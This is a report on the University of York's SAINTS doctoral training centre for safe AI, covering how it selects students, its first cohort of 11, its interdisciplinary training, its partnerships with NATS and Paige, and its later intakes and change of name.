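York had to take applications for the first cohort before its grant began. The grant probably started in March or April 2024, since six months were set aside for preparation, and applications had closed by then. The staff who would run the centre day to day joined later. The University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, a collection of interviews and staff profiles, records that Helen Poyer became centre manager in June 2024 and Alex Blundell-Joyce became coordinator in July. Poyer had previously managed the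 university's administration of research students' progress and examinations, and a large portfolio of UKRI scholarships. York had probably chosen most of the cohort before she arrived, since it held the following year's final selection events in March.

### How York selected students

Applicants for a PhD in the UK usually find a supervisor and propose a project, or apply for a project that a supervisor has advertised, but SAINTS applicants do neither at the start. The best evidence for how applications worked in 2024 is *Applying for SAINTS CDT* (2024), the University of York's interview with Prenika Anand, a member of the first cohort. She describes an initial screening, then an expression of interest and a research proposal, and finally an interview and a group assessment.

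The University of York's answers for 2025 applicants describe the same three stages in more detail:

1. Applicants listed their qualifications, current studies and predicted grades.
2. Those who passed the first stage wrote a statement about their research ideas.
3. Those who passed the second attended a full-day group event on campus, or an online event in the same week. Only at this point did York ask for two references and proof of grades.

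Some details may have differed in 2024. Anand's selection day included a tour of the Institute for Safe Autonomy, but it is unclear whether the event lasted a full day or whether York also offered an online version.

Because the centre's co-investigators were involved in selection, York told the 2025 applicants not to contact them. Applicants who received an offer then worked out their projects with a supervisor.

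Other AI centres give projects more weight. The AI Decisions CDT, a Manchester and Cambridge centre that won funding in the same round as York, admits students "on a project-by-project basis". The UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, run by King's and Imperial, lets applicants propose their own project or choose a defined one. Either way, applicants must review the existing research and suggest what they would do next.

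York's method helps people from universities or countries with few AI safety researchers, because applicants do not need to know any academics in the field. Anand found it easier to concentrate on her research questions without first having to collect references and academic records. York can also see how applicants work with people from other disciplines, which a written proposal would not show.

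The main risk is a poor match between student and supervisor. York might admit an excellent applicant and then find that the obvious supervisor has no time, or that the project needs data nobody can provide. In its answers for a later round, the university warns that projects will depend partly on available datasets and case studies. A group event may also favour confident talkers over people who would do better research, although York also interviews applicants, which reduces this risk.

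Applicants typically needed a first-class degree, or an upper second and a master's, but York would also consider relevant work experience. The degree did not have to be in computer science, and the research areas for 2025 also included engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy and sociology. York set no quota for any discipline and said the numbers would depend on the quality of the candidates. This allows it to take the strongest candidates, but a small discipline could get no students in a given year.

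York does not accept applicants who want to study part-time while working full-time, because UKRI would not pay them a stipend and they would miss much of the shared training. A safety engineer at a car company would have to leave the job or work fewer hours to join, even though York justified the centre partly by industry's need for safety experts.

### The first cohort

At its official launch, the centre reported 11 researchers in its first cohort. This was one more than UKRI's normal minimum and one fewer than the 12 a year that the University of York had announced in November 2023. York's recruitment pages give only the target, and no launch date has been found.

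A shortfall of one student is small, especially after such a short application period. The King's and Imperial centre also took 11 students in its second year (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2020). To reach its planned total of 60, York would need 49 more students over the next four years, or just over 12 a year.

No full list of the first cohort's disciplines and projects has been found. Anand called its members a "very diverse group" who got on well, but did not say how many were lawyers or computer scientists.

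She was the sort of applicant York hoped to attract. She had a master's degree in applied digital health from Oxford, where she wrote her dissertation on whether digital technologies prevent social isolation in older people. She then held a research fellowship on ageing and technology and joined reading groups on AI safety. She wanted to study AI and ageism across several disciplines, but had doubted she would find a programme that supported this.

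York's idea of harm is broad enough to include ageism. For instance, a monitoring system trained mainly on data from younger people might miss signs of illness in older people.

Anand was an international student, so she was particularly worried about getting full funding. She advised future applicants to draw on practical experience when forming their research questions. York published the interview to attract applicants, so it is useful evidence of how selection worked but weak evidence of how satisfied the cohort was.

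### Training people from different disciplines

York expects every student to have basic programming skills. For those who lack them, it planned a free week-long boot camp before the 2025 academic year. York also promised a boot camp on an older programme page. That page lists a stipend of £18,622, lower than the rate for 2025 applicants, so it probably dates from the first recruitment round, and the 2024 students were probably offered a boot camp too. The boot camp is meant to help students examine technical claims, and a week would be too short to train someone from a field such as philosophy as a software engineer.

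Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, with group and individual assessments. The courses cover the technical, legal, ethical and social sides of AI safety, and do not lead to a separate master's degree. After six months, students continue to learn new skills but spend more time on team research and their own PhD topics. Teams work on what York calls "grand challenges" within one of the centre's two research themes. Each student writes an 80,000-word thesis.

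Colin Paterson, who designed the training, wants the courses to help students from different disciplines "speak the same language". This is useful in work on conformal prediction, one of his own interests, in which an AI system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single guess. A car's detector might report that an object is either a pedestrian or a cyclist. An engineer can measure how often such sets contain the right answer, while a lawyer might ask whether a manufacturer acted reasonably in letting the car continue when the detector gave both answers. To work on the problem together, the lawyer needs to understand what the set means and the engineer needs to understand what the law might require.

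Phillip Morgan, who specialises in tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), leads the legal training. Jennifer Chubb is the lead for responsible AI. She helps students write responsible AI action plans and reflect on their placements with partners.

After a month of training, Anand reported that the courses were engaging and suitable for "absolute beginners" in each discipline. A mixed group needs such courses, but each student will already know at least one of the subjects. York also has to fit the courses into a four-year doctorate, and students apply before fully defining their projects. A student at a centre that admits by project could start reading for the thesis sooner.

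### What partners want and what they give

The centre has more than thirty partners, including companies, government bodies, regulators and charities. They offer data, case studies, guest lectures and access to facilities. They also host "research exchanges", in which a student works in industry or the public sector as part of the PhD. Some partners expect to offer jobs to graduates.

NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, handles about 2.5 million flights in a typical year. Sarah Dow, a research manager there, told York in an interview that NATS supports the centre because it needs people who can assure the safety of AI throughout its life. NATS already uses machine learning and expects to use more AI, perhaps to predict conflicts between aircraft or take over routine tasks so that controllers can concentrate on harder decisions. Its systems need approval before use and continual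 assessment afterwards.

NATS also wanted to continue working with York. The two had worked together for about five years on automation in safety-critical systems, including a project called WIZARD, which prototyped how controllers and AI might work as a team.

Suppose NATS wanted to introduce a tool that warns controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. A SAINTS student could study whether controllers who rely on it become slower to notice conflicts themselves, and what evidence would justify letting the tool do more. If large numbers of drones later entered the same airspace, the student could ask whether the original tests still applied. The project would give NATS research on a problem it expects to face and the student access to people who understand air traffic control.

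Dow said less about what NATS would give, and did not mention a sum of money or a number of placements. She advised students to stay in touch with industry partners because this could lead to collaboration, resources and jobs. Her own career shows what industry can teach a researcher. She led a large European project on the spacing of aircraft at airports, from design to validation, and Heathrow began using the resulting tool for arrivals in 2018.

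Paige, which develops AI for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, made more specific promises. In November 2023 it said it would contribute to workshops and lecture on AI safety in pathology, bias in diagnostic AI and ways to study safety in clinical settings. It had also written a letter supporting York's bid. Lectures require much less from a company than a long placement or access to patient data, so the number of partners is a poor measure of how much help the students get.

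Close links with industry could also make students less independent. A student who depends on a company for data, or hopes to work there, may hesitate to publish evidence that its product is unsafe. Chubb's sessions on placements let students discuss such problems, but the terms on which partners share data and allow publication are not public.

Poppy Fynes, a SAINTS researcher whose year of entry is unknown, co-wrote the paper on self-driving trains by Hunter and colleagues. The research involved workers as well as industry, with cooperation from the train drivers' union ASLEF and support from Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling systems.

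### Later intakes

York has since changed its selection process, as its published timetables show:

| Entry | Application deadline | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 17 January 2024 | Three stages, ending in an interview and group assessment |
| September 2025, main round | Not found | Three stages, ending in a full-day event in March |
| September 2025, extra round | 19 May 2025 | Two stages, ending in a one-day event on 10 June, then checks on documents |
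| September 2026 | 7 January 2026 | Probably two stages, ending in a group event and interview |

The extra round suggests that York had not filled its 2025 places as planned, although late withdrawals or additional funding could also explain it. The University of York's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an advertisement placed on 2 May, was open only to people with a law background. York may have advertised separately for other disciplines. If law was the main gap, York's policy of setting no quotas had left the programme short of students in a subject it needed.

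York also limited the advertisement to people who qualified for UK fees, "due to restrictions in funding arrangements". UKRI's 30 per cent cap allows at most 18 international students in a total of 60, and York may already have offered as many international places as it could that year. Applicants in this extra round had 17 days to apply, and York planned to send offers in the week of 16 June, four weeks after the deadline.

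The shorter process seems to have become permanent. The University of York's current programme page describes the first two stages as one, with applicants sending their qualifications and expression of interest together. York removes names and other identifying details before academics assess the applications, which should reduce bias, though a distinctive career may still identify someone. The second stage is an in-person event with round-table discussions and an interview. The page does not mention an online alternative, so applicants abroad may have to pay for a trip to York or give up their application.

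York also gave people more help before they applied for 2026 entry. According to SAINTS CDT's *UKRI AI CDT in Safe AI Systems (SAINTS)*, it held two online information sessions, in November and December 2025, where applicants could question academics and current students. The centre had no students yet when its first cohort applied.

The sizes of the 2025 and 2026 cohorts have not been found. If York met its target in both years, it would have recruited about 35 students by autumn 2026, including the first 11. It planned to open the competition for 2027 entry in November or December 2026.

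### The change of name

The centre won its funding under the title "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems", but now calls itself the centre for "Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems". York was using the new name by November 2024, when it published Anand's interview, but still used the old one in its answers for the main 2025 round. In its answers for the extra round in May 2025, it wrote the new name as "Safe Artificial INTelligence Systems", whose capitals spell SAINTS.

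York's reasons for the new name are unclear, but it is easier to understand and explains the acronym. It also sounds broader, since a chatbot is an AI system but many people would not call it autonomous. The official subject has changed less than the name. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* still describes the research as the "lifelong safety assurance of increasingly autonomous AI systems".
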